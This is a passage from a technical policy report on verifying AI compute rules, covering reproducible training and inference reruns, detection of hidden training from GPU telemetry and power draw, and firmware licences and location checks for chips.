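2. They rerun the stretch before it with more frequent checkpoints, and repeat this until they reach a single training step.
3. They send hashes for every operation in that step. The referee looks for the first operation where the companies started with the same inputs but got different outputs.
4. The referee carries out that one operation and rejects the company whose answer is wrong.

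The method finds the right answer as long as at least one company is honest. With 20 checkpoints at each stage, each company has to repeat less than 6% of its training, and the referee needs only about a hundredth of the computing resources it takes to run the model. But somebody has to pay for a complete second training run, which makes the method impractical for the largest models. For those, a regulator would probably have to rerun a sample instead.

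In 2025 RepOps ran only on Nvidia GPUs. It took less than 30% longer than PyTorch for large matrix multiplications and about 60% longer for a small Llama model on an A100.

*Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete model that Gensyn has since trained with a newer version of RepOps. RepOps now works on Nvidia GPUs, Apple GPUs and ordinary x86 and Arm processors. To get the same bits from all of them, it has to do more than fix the order of addition. Some chips can multiply and add in a single step that rounds once, so RepOps makes every chip do the two steps separately and round twice. Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, so every other chip has to do the same. In general, RepOps has to limit every chip to what the least capable one can do.

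Open-1B is the only one of these projects that went beyond Nvidia's chips, but it didn't include AMD's GPUs, Google's TPUs or Huawei's Ascends, the rivals that matter most for regulation. Adding the Ascend would mean rewriting every operation for CANN with exactly the same order of arithmetic and the same rounding. The Ascend's matrix units might not give programmers enough control to do that at a reasonable speed. RepOps is also proprietary, so a verifier who used it would depend on Gensyn as well as the chipmakers.

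Open-1B has 1.6 billion parameters, and Gensyn trained it on 400 billion tokens with 48 H100s. Donaghy and colleagues compared its speed with an ordinary PyTorch version of the same model:

| System | Tokens per second, 8 H100s | Utilisation | Tokens per second, 48 H100s | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, 16-bit | 288,000 | 40.5% | 1,136,000 | 26.6% |
| RepOps, 16-bit | 23,600 | 3.3% | 129,100 | 3.0% |
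| RepOps, mostly 8-bit integers | 42,100 | 5.9% | 217,500 | 5.1% |

The 16-bit version of RepOps was about 12 times slower than PyTorch on eight GPUs, so Gensyn trained the model mainly with 8-bit integers. Adding integers involves no rounding, so the order of the additions doesn't change the result and the GPU can use its Tensor Cores. Even so, training took 27.8 days, including about six seconds per step for calculating hashes. At PyTorch's speed, it would have taken about four days. The model was also somewhat worse at predicting text than a 16-bit version trained on the same data.

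These slowdowns are much larger than the 60% that Arun and colleagues reported. The newer figures come from tests of only 30 training steps, but they are probably a better guide for large developers because the tests used up to 48 GPUs of a more recent type and a well-optimised PyTorch baseline.

Checking the run is also slow. At the speed of the eight-GPU test, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes to repeat a typical training step and more than two years to repeat every step. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many volunteers to check a few steps each until they have covered the whole run. This would catch even a single false step, but it only works because Gensyn published all its training data, which leading companies are unlikely to do.

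Cooper and colleagues used a system called ReproFuse to fix the order of operations for inference. It does 32-bit arithmetic on the GPU's ordinary cores, whose rounding follows a published standard, instead of on the Tensor Cores. How it divides up a sum depends only on the size of the matrices, not on the chip. Its matrix multiplications gave identical results on the A100, L40S and H100 in every test.

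ReproFuse doesn't control every part of a model, however. Cooper and colleagues tried it on 12 combinations of models and problem sets, and in 11 of them all three GPUs produced identical text. In the twelfth, the outputs differed on one problem because the H100's attention kernel, which ReproFuse doesn't replace, rounded differently.

Because ReproFuse avoids the Tensor Cores, its matrix multiplications were 2.4 times slower than a 32-bit Tensor Core mode when generating text and 5.6 times slower when reading prompts. The 16-bit modes that developers normally use are faster still. In principle the method could work on any chip that follows the same arithmetic standard, but the team has not tested it on another vendor's hardware and calls this an open problem.

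ReproFuse and RepOps would also give different results from each other, because ReproFuse multiplies and adds in one step with one rounding, while RepOps rounds twice. A law requiring "reproducible" training would therefore also have to specify the exact arithmetic. Otherwise, the developer and the verifier could both comply and still get different results.

### Imitating a chip's arithmetic

Hawkeye gives the extra work to the verifier instead of the developer. The developer runs its normal kernels at full speed, and the verifier uses an ordinary processor to imitate the Tensor Cores, including their rounding errors.

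Badash and colleagues worked out the hidden rules by giving the Tensor Cores carefully chosen numbers. In one test, the Tensor Core added three products: 1, −1 and a tiny number. The first two cancel out, so the answer should be the tiny number, unless the Tensor Core has already dropped it for lack of space. They made the number smaller until it disappeared and found that the circuits keep 24 bits on Ampere and 25 on Hopper. Other tests showed the order of addition, and that both generations cut off extra digits instead of rounding to the nearest value.

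The resulting simulator matched the real chips on all 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices. The tests covered the Ampere, Ada Lovelace and Hopper generations, with 16-bit and 8-bit formats. The paper's introduction gives a short sum that comes to 0 on an L40S and 0.0020 on an A100. That difference still needs explaining, because the paper later says that the Tensor Cores of the two chips' generations have the same structure.

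Nobody has yet built Hawkeye into a complete model. To do that, a verifier would also need to know how each of the developer's kernels combines its tiles, and attention would require more reverse engineering. The simulator is also slow, but that matters less when the verifier checks only a small sample.

The published tests don't cover Nvidia's Blackwell chips or their 4-bit formats, and Badash and colleagues leave other vendors to future work. They expect their tests to carry over, which is plausible because any matrix unit has to add products in some order and round the total in some way. The verifier would need at least one of the new chips to run the tests on, but could then rerun the computations on ordinary processors. This could greatly help an international agreement, because inspectors could study one Ascend and then check Huawei's customers without running a cluster of Ascends themselves.

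### Requiring the same chip

The simplest way to get identical results is to make the verifier use the same hardware as the developer. EigenAI, an inference service from the blockchain company Eigen Labs, does this. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) explains that each request specifies one GPU architecture, one driver version and one exact package of software. The service also uses its own kernels, which always add numbers in the same order.

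The operator publishes an encrypted record of each request and answer. If someone challenges an answer, a committee of verifiers reruns the request on the same kind of GPU, inside trusted hardware that keeps the text private. They check whether every byte of the new answer matches the original. If fewer than two thirds of the committee confirm the answer, the operator loses money it put up as a deposit.

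In the company's own tests of EigenAI, two machines with H100s gave identical results in all 10,000 runs, even when other work was competing for the GPUs. No results matched between an A100 and an H100. EigenAI therefore needs a separate group of verifiers for each architecture. Making results reproducible added only 1.8% to the time a request took.

Faulty memory caused some mismatches during testing until the team turned on error correction. A regulator would have to allow for this, because a mismatch can come from a defective chip as well as from a dishonest developer.

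Rerunning a computation requires no new mathematics for each new chip, but the inspector needs chips of the same kind. Export controls make these hard to get. A Chinese inspector checking an American training run on B200s would need B200s, which the US normally refuses to sell to China. An American inspector checking a run on Huawei's Ascend 910C would have to use a chip that BIS has warned companies against using. The developer could lend the inspector some of its own machines, but then the inspector would have to trust hardware and drivers that the developer had controlled.

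### The cost of being checkable

The fastest kernels are usually the hardest to reproduce on other hardware, because they use features specific to one chip. FlashAttention-4, for example, gets much of its speed from a schedule designed for the B200 and from its own approximation of exponentials. Software for another chip could reproduce that arithmetic exactly only by forgoing the methods that run fastest on that chip.

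The slowdown from making a computation repeatable depends mainly on how different the verifier's chip is allowed to be. EigenAI, which requires the same GPU everywhere, lost about 2% of its speed. Open-1B, which anyone can check on a laptop, ran at a seventh to a fifth of PyTorch's speed. The two projects did different kinds of work, so not all of the gap is due to the choice of hardware. Training on many machines also requires adding up their results in a fixed order. On six machines, this step took 3.5 times as long in Open-1B as with Nvidia's communication library.

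A slowdown like Open-1B's would be very hard for a large developer to accept. A cluster that could reach the EU's threshold in a month at 40% utilisation would need eight months at 5%. It can also cancel out the advantage of a better chip. With ReproFuse, an L40S was faster than an H100 on four of the five types of layer that Cooper and colleagues timed, because the H100's main strength is its Tensor Cores.

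If the original run used kernels that add numbers in an unpredictable order, no later rerun can be certain to match it. A regulator that wants exact checks would therefore have to require software that adds them in a predictable order from the first training step, and developers would have to accept its drawbacks before they start. They would also have to keep the same versions of their kernels, libraries and drivers available for as long as anyone might want to check.

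A sensible rule would probably require exact results only on the developer's own type of chip, and use statistical tests where a company only has to show which model it is running. That would keep the cost low, but it would make verification depend on the same few vendors as AI development. As long as most developers use Nvidia, a verifier can cover much of the industry with a few kinds of GPU. For each new family of chips, the verifier has to buy another set of machines and learn another software stack, which may not support exact reruns, as with the first version of DeepInfer on Huawei's chips.

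## Recognising training from telemetry and power draw

Reruns can't uncover undeclared training, so a verifier has to recognise it from signs such as a chip's memory use or power draw. Methods range from reading Nvidia's counters to putting a meter on a data centre's power supply. They recognise ordinary training well in published tests, but the measurements all came from Nvidia chips, and the data-centre study used simulated power.

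### Why training looks different from inference

A verifier may need to distinguish training from inference because many rules treat them differently. Compute thresholds, for example, don't count the operations used to serve a finished model to customers. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites a proposed international agreement that would restrict large training runs but allow inference. A cloud company that wants to warn a regulator about a large training run also has to know which of a customer's chip-hours went into training. The US exemption for recommender systems would require a finer distinction, because both exempt and controlled uses can involve training.

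Training and inference differ in several ways that a verifier can measure:

- The optimiser step. After the forward and backward passes of a training step, the optimiser updates the model's weights. Inference has no such update. The update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the chip draws less current for a moment, and this dip returns with every step.
- Memory. A chip in training has to hold intermediate results and extra values for updating each weight. Its memory use usually climbs at the start of a run and then levels off.
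- Communication. At the end of each step, the chips in a cluster exchange their results. Their power draw falls while they wait for one another.

To recognise training, a classifier has to look at how several signals change over time, because no single measurement is enough. Rahman and Tajdari tested a simple one, the ratio of operations a chip performs to bytes it moves from memory. They ran 286 non-training configurations on an Nvidia H100 NVL, and 101 (35%) fell within the range typical of training. Reading a long prompt, for instance, uses a chip much as the forward pass of training does. Changing the number format also shifted the ratio for the same task.

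### Telemetry from Nvidia's tools

Nvidia's management library, NVML, reports basic measurements from a GPU to the host computer. Rahman and Tajdari read nine of them once a second: power, temperature, two clock speeds, memory in use, how busy the processor and the memory are, and the traffic in each direction between the GPU and the host. None of these readings contains a model's weights or training data, so a developer could share them without revealing its main secrets.

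They recorded 1,404 labelled runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200:

| Class | Runs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 867 | Image models, fine-tuning, language models of up to 70 billion parameters; 421 of the runs were disguised |
| Inference | 352 | Chat models of up to 671 billion parameters, speech recognition, image generation |
| Other | 185 | Scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering, idle chips |

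The software cuts each recording into short windows and computes 166 features per window, such as the average power, how much the power varies and how regularly it repeats. A random forest, made up of 400 decision trees that vote, then classifies the window. In the version meant for practical use, one forest decides whether the work is AI, and a second decides whether it is training or inference. The second forest ignores absolute levels of power and memory because they would mostly reveal how large the chip is.

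With 30-second windows, the classifier was 98.2% accurate at detecting whether a chip was training. It caught 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the others. That false-alarm rate is a problem if training is rare. If only 100 of 10,000 windows contained training, the classifier would flag about 99 of them and about 300 of the others, so three quarters of its alarms would be false. A verifier could reduce this by waiting for several alarms in a row, though a workload that is misclassified once may well be misclassified repeatedly.

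Reading these counters didn't measurably slow the GPU. Rahman and Tajdari contrast this with an earlier method that used Nsight Compute, Nvidia's tool for analysing kernels, and added 1,200–5,300% to the running time, so a one-hour job would have taken 13 to 54 hours.

Ansari cites an earlier classifier that recognised training with 95% accuracy, but only among users who weren't trying to hide it. Rahman and Tajdari also tested 20 families of disguise, each time leaving one family out of the classifier's training data. When the designers of the disguises had no access to the classifier, it caught 95.2% of the unfamiliar disguises on average. When they could examine an earlier version of it, it caught 43–87%. It did best on disguised training that used several GPUs, catching at least 99.6%. This result matters most for rules about large models, which no single GPU could train in a reasonable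 time. But the tests used at most eight GPUs in one machine, and all the disguises worked through PyTorch. The researchers didn't test disguises that used custom kernels.

The method also assumes the readings are genuine, although they pass through software that the chips' operator may control. On one desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared Nvidia's power readings with those from a meter at the wall socket. For ordinary workloads, each extra watt the GPU reported matched about 0.97 watts at the wall. The sensor is therefore reasonably accurate when nobody interferes with it, but its accuracy doesn't help a verifier who receives falsified readings.

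Of these studies, this one has the best evidence on transfer between chips. The researchers tested the classifier on each of nine GPU models after training it on the other eight. It was right every time for eight of the models and more than 99% of the time for the B200. These scores are higher than the overall 98.2%, probably because the classifier had already seen many of the same programs on other chips. The B200 was also not entirely new to the classifier, which had trained on two consumer cards of the same Blackwell generation.

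A harder test used data from one GPU model to recognise training on another. Accuracy stayed above 90% when both were data-centre chips, even across generations, but a classifier trained only on a consumer card often scored below 50% on data-centre chips. A regulator with a varied collection of Nvidia data-centre chips could therefore expect to start with a fairly accurate classifier for the next generation.

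### Timing and memory challenges

A verifier who doesn't trust the counters can give the chip a task and time the answer. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) tested several such tasks on two Nvidia chips, the T4 and the H100. Some are puzzles that occupy the processor, and the answer takes longer if another program is using the same circuits. One puzzle consists of large matrix multiplications on the Tensor Cores, so AI work slows it the most.

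Another task checks what is in the chip's memory:

1. The verifier fills much of the GPU's memory with random data, 60 gigabytes in the H100 tests.
2. At an unpredictable moment, the verifier sends a random number. The GPU has to combine it with the stored data in a calculation that reads the data in an irregular order.
3. The verifier checks both the answer and the time it took.

If the data had moved to the host computer's memory, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer. A very large language model running on the same H100 pushed out part of the test data and caused a visible delay. The check uses little power because it runs only occasionally, but it would leave the customer only 20 of an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. The puzzles need less memory but noticeably slow down the customer's work.

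These tasks show how heavily someone is using a GPU, but not whether they are training a model. A busy chat service could produce the same delays as a training run. Monfared and colleagues give no rates for false alarms or missed cases, so it is hard to say how much a regulator could rely on the results.

The same paper describes a numerical fingerprint that identifies a GPU's model from the small rounding differences between chips that make exact reruns difficult. The GPU performs a fixed series of matrix calculations in several batch sizes, which causes Nvidia's libraries to use different kernels. The software then turns the pattern of rounding errors into a short code. According to earlier research that Monfared and colleagues cite, the pattern is the same for all GPUs of one model and differs between models. A verifier could use it to check that the chip that answered a challenge was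 an H100.

The fingerprint depends on software as well as hardware. If an update to cuBLAS changed its choice of kernel, a genuine H100 could produce a different code, so the verifier would need a separate reference for each version of the library. The fingerprint is weak evidence without a time limit, because Badash and colleagues have shown that an ordinary processor can imitate a Tensor Core's rounding, though slowly. Monfared and colleagues don't consider it a secure way to tie a result to a chip.

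The memory check should work in principle on any AI chip with its own fast memory. But the code for all these tasks uses CUDA, and the normal answer times apply only to particular GPUs. To challenge an Ascend chip, a verifier would have to rewrite the tasks for CANN and make them fast enough that a late answer would be suspicious.

### Current measured outside the chip

A sensor on a power cable works without the operator's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the cable that supplies an Nvidia H200 NVL. The probe took about ten million readings a second and recorded 930 traces of five seconds each. The traces covered 17 open-weight language models, with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters, and 25 programs unrelated to AI. For each language model, they recorded inference and three kinds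 of training, ten times each.

Gargiulo and Kulp trained a two-stage random forest on traces from some of the language models and tested it on traces from the rest. It sorted the traces into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time, because there were more training traces than any other kind. Because of this imbalance, they also report a macro F1 score of 0.955, which is the average of the F1 scores for the three classes. The F1 score for a class combines the share of that class's traces that the classifier finds with the share of its guesses for that class that are right.

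The optimiser update was the clearest sign of training, and nearly all the useful information lay below 20 kHz. When the researchers reduced the number of readings 256-fold, accuracy fell only to about 95%, so a much cheaper sensor might work almost as well.

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded another 680 traces of training under four kinds of disguise. For three of them, the classifier detected at least 99% of the traces, even when its training data did not include that disguise. For the fourth, it detected 48–88%. Adding a separate rule to detect the optimiser update raised this to at least 98%.

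All of these results come from one chip. The "inference" traces covered only the stage in which a model reads its input, not the stage in which it generates text. A real chat service does both, and generating text uses the chip quite differently. The H200 NVL is also a plug-in card with its own power cable, while many data-centre GPUs get their power through a circuit board. The probe would have to go in a different place on those chips, and the signal might change.

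*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a method that avoids transferring a classifier between chips. The verifier records the permitted work on the chip it will monitor, then looks for anything that doesn't resemble those recordings, so it needs no examples of training. The software scores each five-second window by how unusual it is. The verifier sets the limit at the score that 5% of windows exceed in a second set of permitted recordings, and the alarm goes off when three out of five successive windows exceed that limit.

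Kimpson tested this on one H200 with 23.4 hours of recordings. The method flagged at least 99.9% of the training windows, including those under five kinds of disguise. In continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training that counted towards the test, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 GPUs would produce over 1,100 false alarms an hour, so a verifier would have to combine results from many chips.

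The recordings have to be complete. When Kimpson left out recordings of the idle chip, the monitor raised an alarm almost the whole time the chip was idle. A less obvious mistake was to use idle recordings to set the alarm limit but leave them out of the data from which the software learns normal work. The limit then rose so high that the monitor raised no alarms and missed all 188 episodes. A verifier can expose this fault by running known training as a test. The faulty monitor flagged 0.17% of this training, while the working one flagged all of it. An operator who contaminated the recordings could also stop the monitor from detecting training, and this test would not always reveal it.

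The method flags anything unfamiliar, so it probably depends more on stable software than an ordinary classifier does. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the recordings, the monitor flagged every window of prompt reading. A legitimate change, such as a new attention kernel or a different model, could have the same effect. The experiment used one small model with 168 million parameters, so it doesn't show how many recordings a company with dozens of models and frequent updates would need.

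### Power at the data-centre meter

A meter on a whole data centre or a row of racks is easier to install and protect than thousands of probes. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied what such a meter could detect, using only simulated power traces. The training part of the simulation follows a published model whose figures come from real data centres. The researchers built the inference part themselves and have not checked it against measurements.

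In large training runs, the chips work hard during the forward and backward passes, then draw about 30% less power while they exchange results. This cycle repeats roughly once a second. Its exact speed drifts, for example when one slow chip delays the others, so a test that looks for one fixed frequency soon loses it. Kimpson and colleagues use a method that follows the drift:

1. Divide five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds.
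2. In each piece, measure the strength of every frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. Divide it by the median strength for that piece and take the logarithm. A frequency ten times as strong as the median scores ln 10 ≈ 2.3.
3. Find the path from piece to piece with the highest total score, taking off one point for each step of 0.0625 cycles per second that the path moves up or down.
4. Raise an alarm if the average score is higher than 99% of simulated traces without a large training run.

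A strong signal scores high enough to outweigh the penalty for small changes in frequency, while random fluctuations from inference don't form a high-scoring path. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in a five-minute window. A fixed-frequency test detected 98% when the cycle was perfectly steady, but only 59% when it drifted modestly.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each one over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the method detected only a third of the runs. Ordinary electricity meters that report averages over many minutes would miss the cycle completely.

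Kimpson and colleagues tried eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings, and the method still caught training in at least 95% of five-minute windows at 43 of them. The most effective disguise hid training in 73% of windows, but a full day of monitoring caught 87% of the runs that used it. In a small experiment on a real A100, training under this disguise needed 93% more computation to reach the same result.

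This method depends least on the vendor, because the power cycle comes from many chips working in step and should also appear on Ascends or TPUs. Software still affects how clear the cycle is, since good communication code lets chips keep calculating while data moves between them, which would make the drop in power smaller. Huawei's Ascend 950 has a separate engine for these transfers, so a cluster of them could show a fainter cycle than an Nvidia cluster. Equipment that smooths a data centre's power use to protect the electricity grid can also hide the cycle, unless the verifier puts the meter between that equipment and the chips.

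Training can also be missed if its steps are long. Gensyn's Open-1B took about half a minute per step, largely because its exactly reproducible arithmetic was slow. The frequency of its main cycle would probably have been far below the range that Kimpson and colleagues searched. A verifier could search lower frequencies, but would need longer recordings. Some honest inference also has a regular cycle, especially when a company processes a large batch of documents at once, and a verifier can't tell this from training using the meter alone.

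### Power and the amount of computation

Even a verifier who recognises training from its power draw may not be able to tell how much computation it used. A chip's power is roughly

P = r × F + P₀

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each one takes and P₀ is the power for everything else, such as cooling. The meter measures only P. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the chip's voltage and even the values it multiplies. If a trillion operations can take anything from 0.5 to 1 joule, then 1,000 joules could mean 1,000 trillion operations or 2,000 trillion.

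Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured these ranges on Nvidia A100s. They assumed that the declared work really ran and estimated how much hidden work could have run alongside it without the power readings ruling it out. In the worst case, this was 116% of the most work the chip could have done in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work might use a faster format. An A100 can perform 624 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second, but only 312 trillion 16-bit operations.

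That worst case combines extremes that may never occur together, but an actual schedule that Kimpson and colleagues constructed could still hide 41%. With much more information, including a rerun of the declared work under known conditions, the verifier could reduce the uncertainty to 5.9%. Power readings alone are therefore a poor way to check a compute threshold. The uncertainty could be greater on newer chips, because the B300's 4-bit peak is six times its 16-bit peak.

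### Moving to a new chip

The methods differ in what a verifier would have to do when the hardware or software changes:

| Method | Chips in the tests | Next Nvidia generation | Another vendor | New software on the same chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia telemetry | Nine Nvidia GPU models | Over 90% accuracy between data-centre chips | Find equivalent counters and retrain | Retest, especially with custom kernels |
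| Timing and memory challenges | T4, H100 | Measure new normal times | Rewrite the CUDA code | Update the fingerprint |
| Current probe with a classifier | One H200 | Retest and probably retrain | Retest and probably retrain | Retest |
| Current probe with recordings of permitted work | One H200 | Make new recordings | Make new recordings | Probably make new recordings |
| Data-centre meter | None (simulation) | Check the cycle on real clusters | Check the cycle on real clusters | Check that the cycle is still visible |

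Retraining a classifier doesn't require much computing. Rahman and Tajdari's whole data set took about 117 GPU-hours, an average of 13 for each GPU model. Gargiulo and Kulp's 930 traces add up to less than 80 minutes of recording. Most of the work is in getting a representative set of examples:

1. Obtain the new chip and enough working software to run typical training, inference and non-AI programs on it.
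2. Decide which measurements correspond to the old ones. NVML's figure for GPU use, for example, is the share of time in which any kernel is running, and another vendor's figure may mean something else.
3. Record labelled runs with several models, number formats and versions of the main libraries.
4. Test the classifier on models, software versions and disguises that were not in its training data.
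5. Set the alarm limit using ordinary work from the data centre that the verifier will monitor.

An immature software stack makes it hard to get good examples for training a classifier. New kernels sped up DeepSeek V4 Pro a hundredfold on AMD's MI355X within about a month. They must also have changed the chip's pattern of power and memory use, so a classifier trained in the first week could easily have failed by the fifth. Huawei's stack is also changing quickly, so a verifier would need to retest an Ascend classifier after each major release of CANN.

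### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes the distinction between training and inference less clear. The model generates many answers, another program scores them, and an optimiser then adjusts the weights to make good answers more likely. Generating the answers is inference, though its only purpose is to train the model. Rahman and Tajdari don't list reinforcement learning among their workloads, and neither do Gargiulo and Kulp, so neither pair's accuracy figures cover it.

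Chips could spend most of such a run on work that looks like inference. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the chips reach 5% utilisation when they generate text and 40% when they update the model, the time per token is proportional to 2 / 0.05 = 40 for generation and 6 / 0.40 = 15 for training. Generation then accounts for a quarter of the operations but about 73% of the chips' time. Its share of the time is even higher if the developer discards most of the answers and trains on the best ones.

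If the same chips do both training and inference, a monitor should still be able to recognise the training updates. Kimpson's probe detected bursts of training as short as five seconds during inference. The slower, irregular rhythm of these updates would be harder to detect with a data-centre meter, because Kimpson and colleagues designed their method for training that repeats at a fairly steady pace.

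Training is much harder to recognise if a developer uses separate groups of chips to generate answers and to update the model. The group that generates answers never performs a backward pass or an optimiser update, and its power draw could look just like that of a chat service. Classifying this work as inference would be technically correct, but the computation might still count towards the EU's threshold, which includes the generation of some synthetic training data.

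Traffic between the groups might reveal such a run. The generating chips need fresh copies of the weights as training proceeds, and for a model with 70 billion parameters in a 16-bit format, each copy is 140 gigabytes. A chat service seldom replaces its whole model, so frequent transfers of that size would be suspicious. A verifier would have to monitor the network as well as the power supply to detect them. Tracking the generated text would be harder still, because a developer could store it for months and then use it to train a model in another data centre.

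## Controls built into drivers, firmware and chips

A control in the driver, firmware or chip could stop or slow forbidden work, whereas reruns and power meters can expose a breach only after it has begun. Engineers have proposed several such controls, which differ mainly in how much they rely on software the chip's owner might be able to change.

| Control | What goes in | What it checks | What happens next | Who has to cooperate |
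|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver limit | The customer's ordinary work | Whether the work looks like a forbidden kind | The driver slows or refuses it | The vendor, and owners who install the driver |
| Firmware licence | A signed licence for one chip | The signature, the chip's identity and the remaining allowance | Without a valid licence, the chip stops computing | The vendor and a regulator |
| Location check | A message from a server in a known place | Which chip replies, and how quickly | A late or wrong reply prompts an investigation | The data centre, and usually the vendor |
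| Hardware throttle | A signed command from an authority | Whether the command is genuine | A genuine command slows the chip | The vendor, which has to redesign the chip |
| Guarantee processor | A description of the work and a set of rules | Whether the work matches the description and obeys the rules | The processor withholds a certificate or blocks the work | The data centre, makers of network equipment and ideally the vendor |

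### Limits and records in software

A driver could refuse to run work it detects as forbidden. Nvidia restricted cryptocurrency mining on some graphics cards in 2021. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, considers such a limit harder to build than a simple licence because it has to distinguish between kinds of work. Training would probably be harder to detect than mining, since it uses the same matrix multiplications as inference and much scientific work. Developers also change the patterns the driver looks for when they write new kernels. Third parties have removed driver-level limits before.

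A more modest use of software is to keep a record that an auditor can trust. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes systems in which secret keys inside the processor and the GPU sign a list of the programs and data that the machine has loaded. An auditor with the full logs can check that the declared software ran. But the owner can still run other software on the same chips without recording it, so the method can support an honest claim but can't enforce a rule. The auditor would also have to work out what each hand-written kernel in the log does.

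### Licences in firmware

Firmware is harder to replace than a driver, because a chip can refuse to start unless its manufacturer has signed the firmware. Petrie's design uses this protection for "offline licensing", in which a chip works only while it has a current licence:

1. When the chip starts up, or has used up its licence, it looks for a new one in its memory.
2. It checks that the licence names this particular chip, carries the regulator's signature and has a higher number than any licence it has used before.
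3. It records the number and adds the licence's allowance of clock cycles to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero the chip stops, and it refuses all further computation until the owner supplies another licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which would last an H100 a little over six days at roughly 1.8 billion cycles per second. Short licences let a regulator cut off a chip quickly, but the chip must record each one in tamper-resistant memory. Petrie thinks a chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits of this memory. If each licence took one bit, 100 bits would last about 21 months. The regulator would have to issue larger licences and accept a slower cut-off, or require the chip to get permission each time it starts.

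Hand-written kernels don't interfere with this control, because a clock cycle counts the same whatever the chip is doing. But better software gets more work out of each cycle, so the licence only roughly limits the amount of training.

Only the manufacturer can sign the firmware, so adding a licence check would require Nvidia's help. Petrie reads the H100's documentation as showing that the chip already verifies its firmware and can block a return to older versions. On that basis, Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months, a sturdier version six months and deployment about a year. The check would have to be in firmware that the chip can't start without, which might rule out the optional firmware on the GPU System Processor.

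Chips that Nvidia has already sold are a bigger problem. Their owners would have to install the new firmware, and Petrie suggests making this a condition of the warranty or future purchases. That might persuade a cloud company, but smugglers have no warranty. If a signed release has a flaw, attackers could also exploit it indefinitely on any chip that is never updated to a later version.

### Finding out where a chip is

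A location check sends a message to the chip from a server in a known place and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so the greatest possible distance is

d = ½ × t × 200,000 km/s

where t is the time for the round trip in seconds. A reply after 0.79 milliseconds means that the chip is within 79 kilometres. The operator can add a delay but can't make the signal travel faster, so a quick reply proves that something is near the server, while a slow one proves very little. The checks therefore need trusted servers close to the places where the chips should be.

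The server also has to verify which chip replied. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs can sign a message with a secret key, but Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access and advanced tools might extract the key. Another machine could then reply from the approved site after the real chip had been moved. Their alternative identifies a GPU by tiny manufacturing differences. The GPU's multiprocessors race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it forms the fingerprint. The server sends a new random seed each time, which changes the race, so the operator can't reuse an old answer.

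Tee and Happel tested this on 24 Nvidia H200s, running each GPU ten times with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in total. Matching a single run to the closest stored fingerprint identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 97.3% to 99.5%. Using the better match from two runs identified it every time, though the interval's lower bound was 98.5%. Choosing among 24 GPUs is much easier than choosing among hundreds of thousands. The matching also always returned a registered GPU, so the test doesn't show how often the method would wrongly accept an unregistered chip.

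Another difficulty is that each run took about 2.9 seconds, far longer than the signal takes to travel. If an operator found a way to run the test 1% faster, the 29 milliseconds saved would allow the chip to be about 2,900 kilometres further away. Tee and Happel acknowledge this kind of risk, and say they have not yet established whether the fingerprints survive transport, changes in temperature and years of use.

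Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, instead measured how long each multiprocessor takes to read different parts of the GPU's memory. They rented one each of five Nvidia GPU models: the V100, H200, B200, RTX 5090 and RTX PRO 6000. On the RTX 5090, the pattern of read times hardly changed during six hours of heavy work. A classifier also correctly matched all 358 multiprocessors on the RTX 5090 and RTX PRO 6000 to their GPU. But these are different products with different numbers of multiprocessors, so this result doesn't show that the method can distinguish two GPUs of the same model. For evidence that it can, Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research.

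Their location results are more useful. They timed signals to the B200 from 169 internet measurement points and discarded one that reported an impossibly fast reply. The other 168 placed the GPU within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations in the test. The error was up to 270 kilometres for the V100, which was further from the measurement points. A weaker version of the test, which timed signals outwards from a machine in Sofia, ruled out only nine of 11 false locations and did not rule out Reykjavik.

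Alpay and Alpay argue that the fingerprint stops an operator from passing the challenge to a different GPU. That is doubtful if the pattern is the same every time, because an operator could record it before moving the chip. Tee and Happel address this problem by changing the seeds. Both methods use CUDA programs, so a version for Ascend chips would need new code and new reference measurements.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

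The US is close to requiring location checks by law. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of advanced chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

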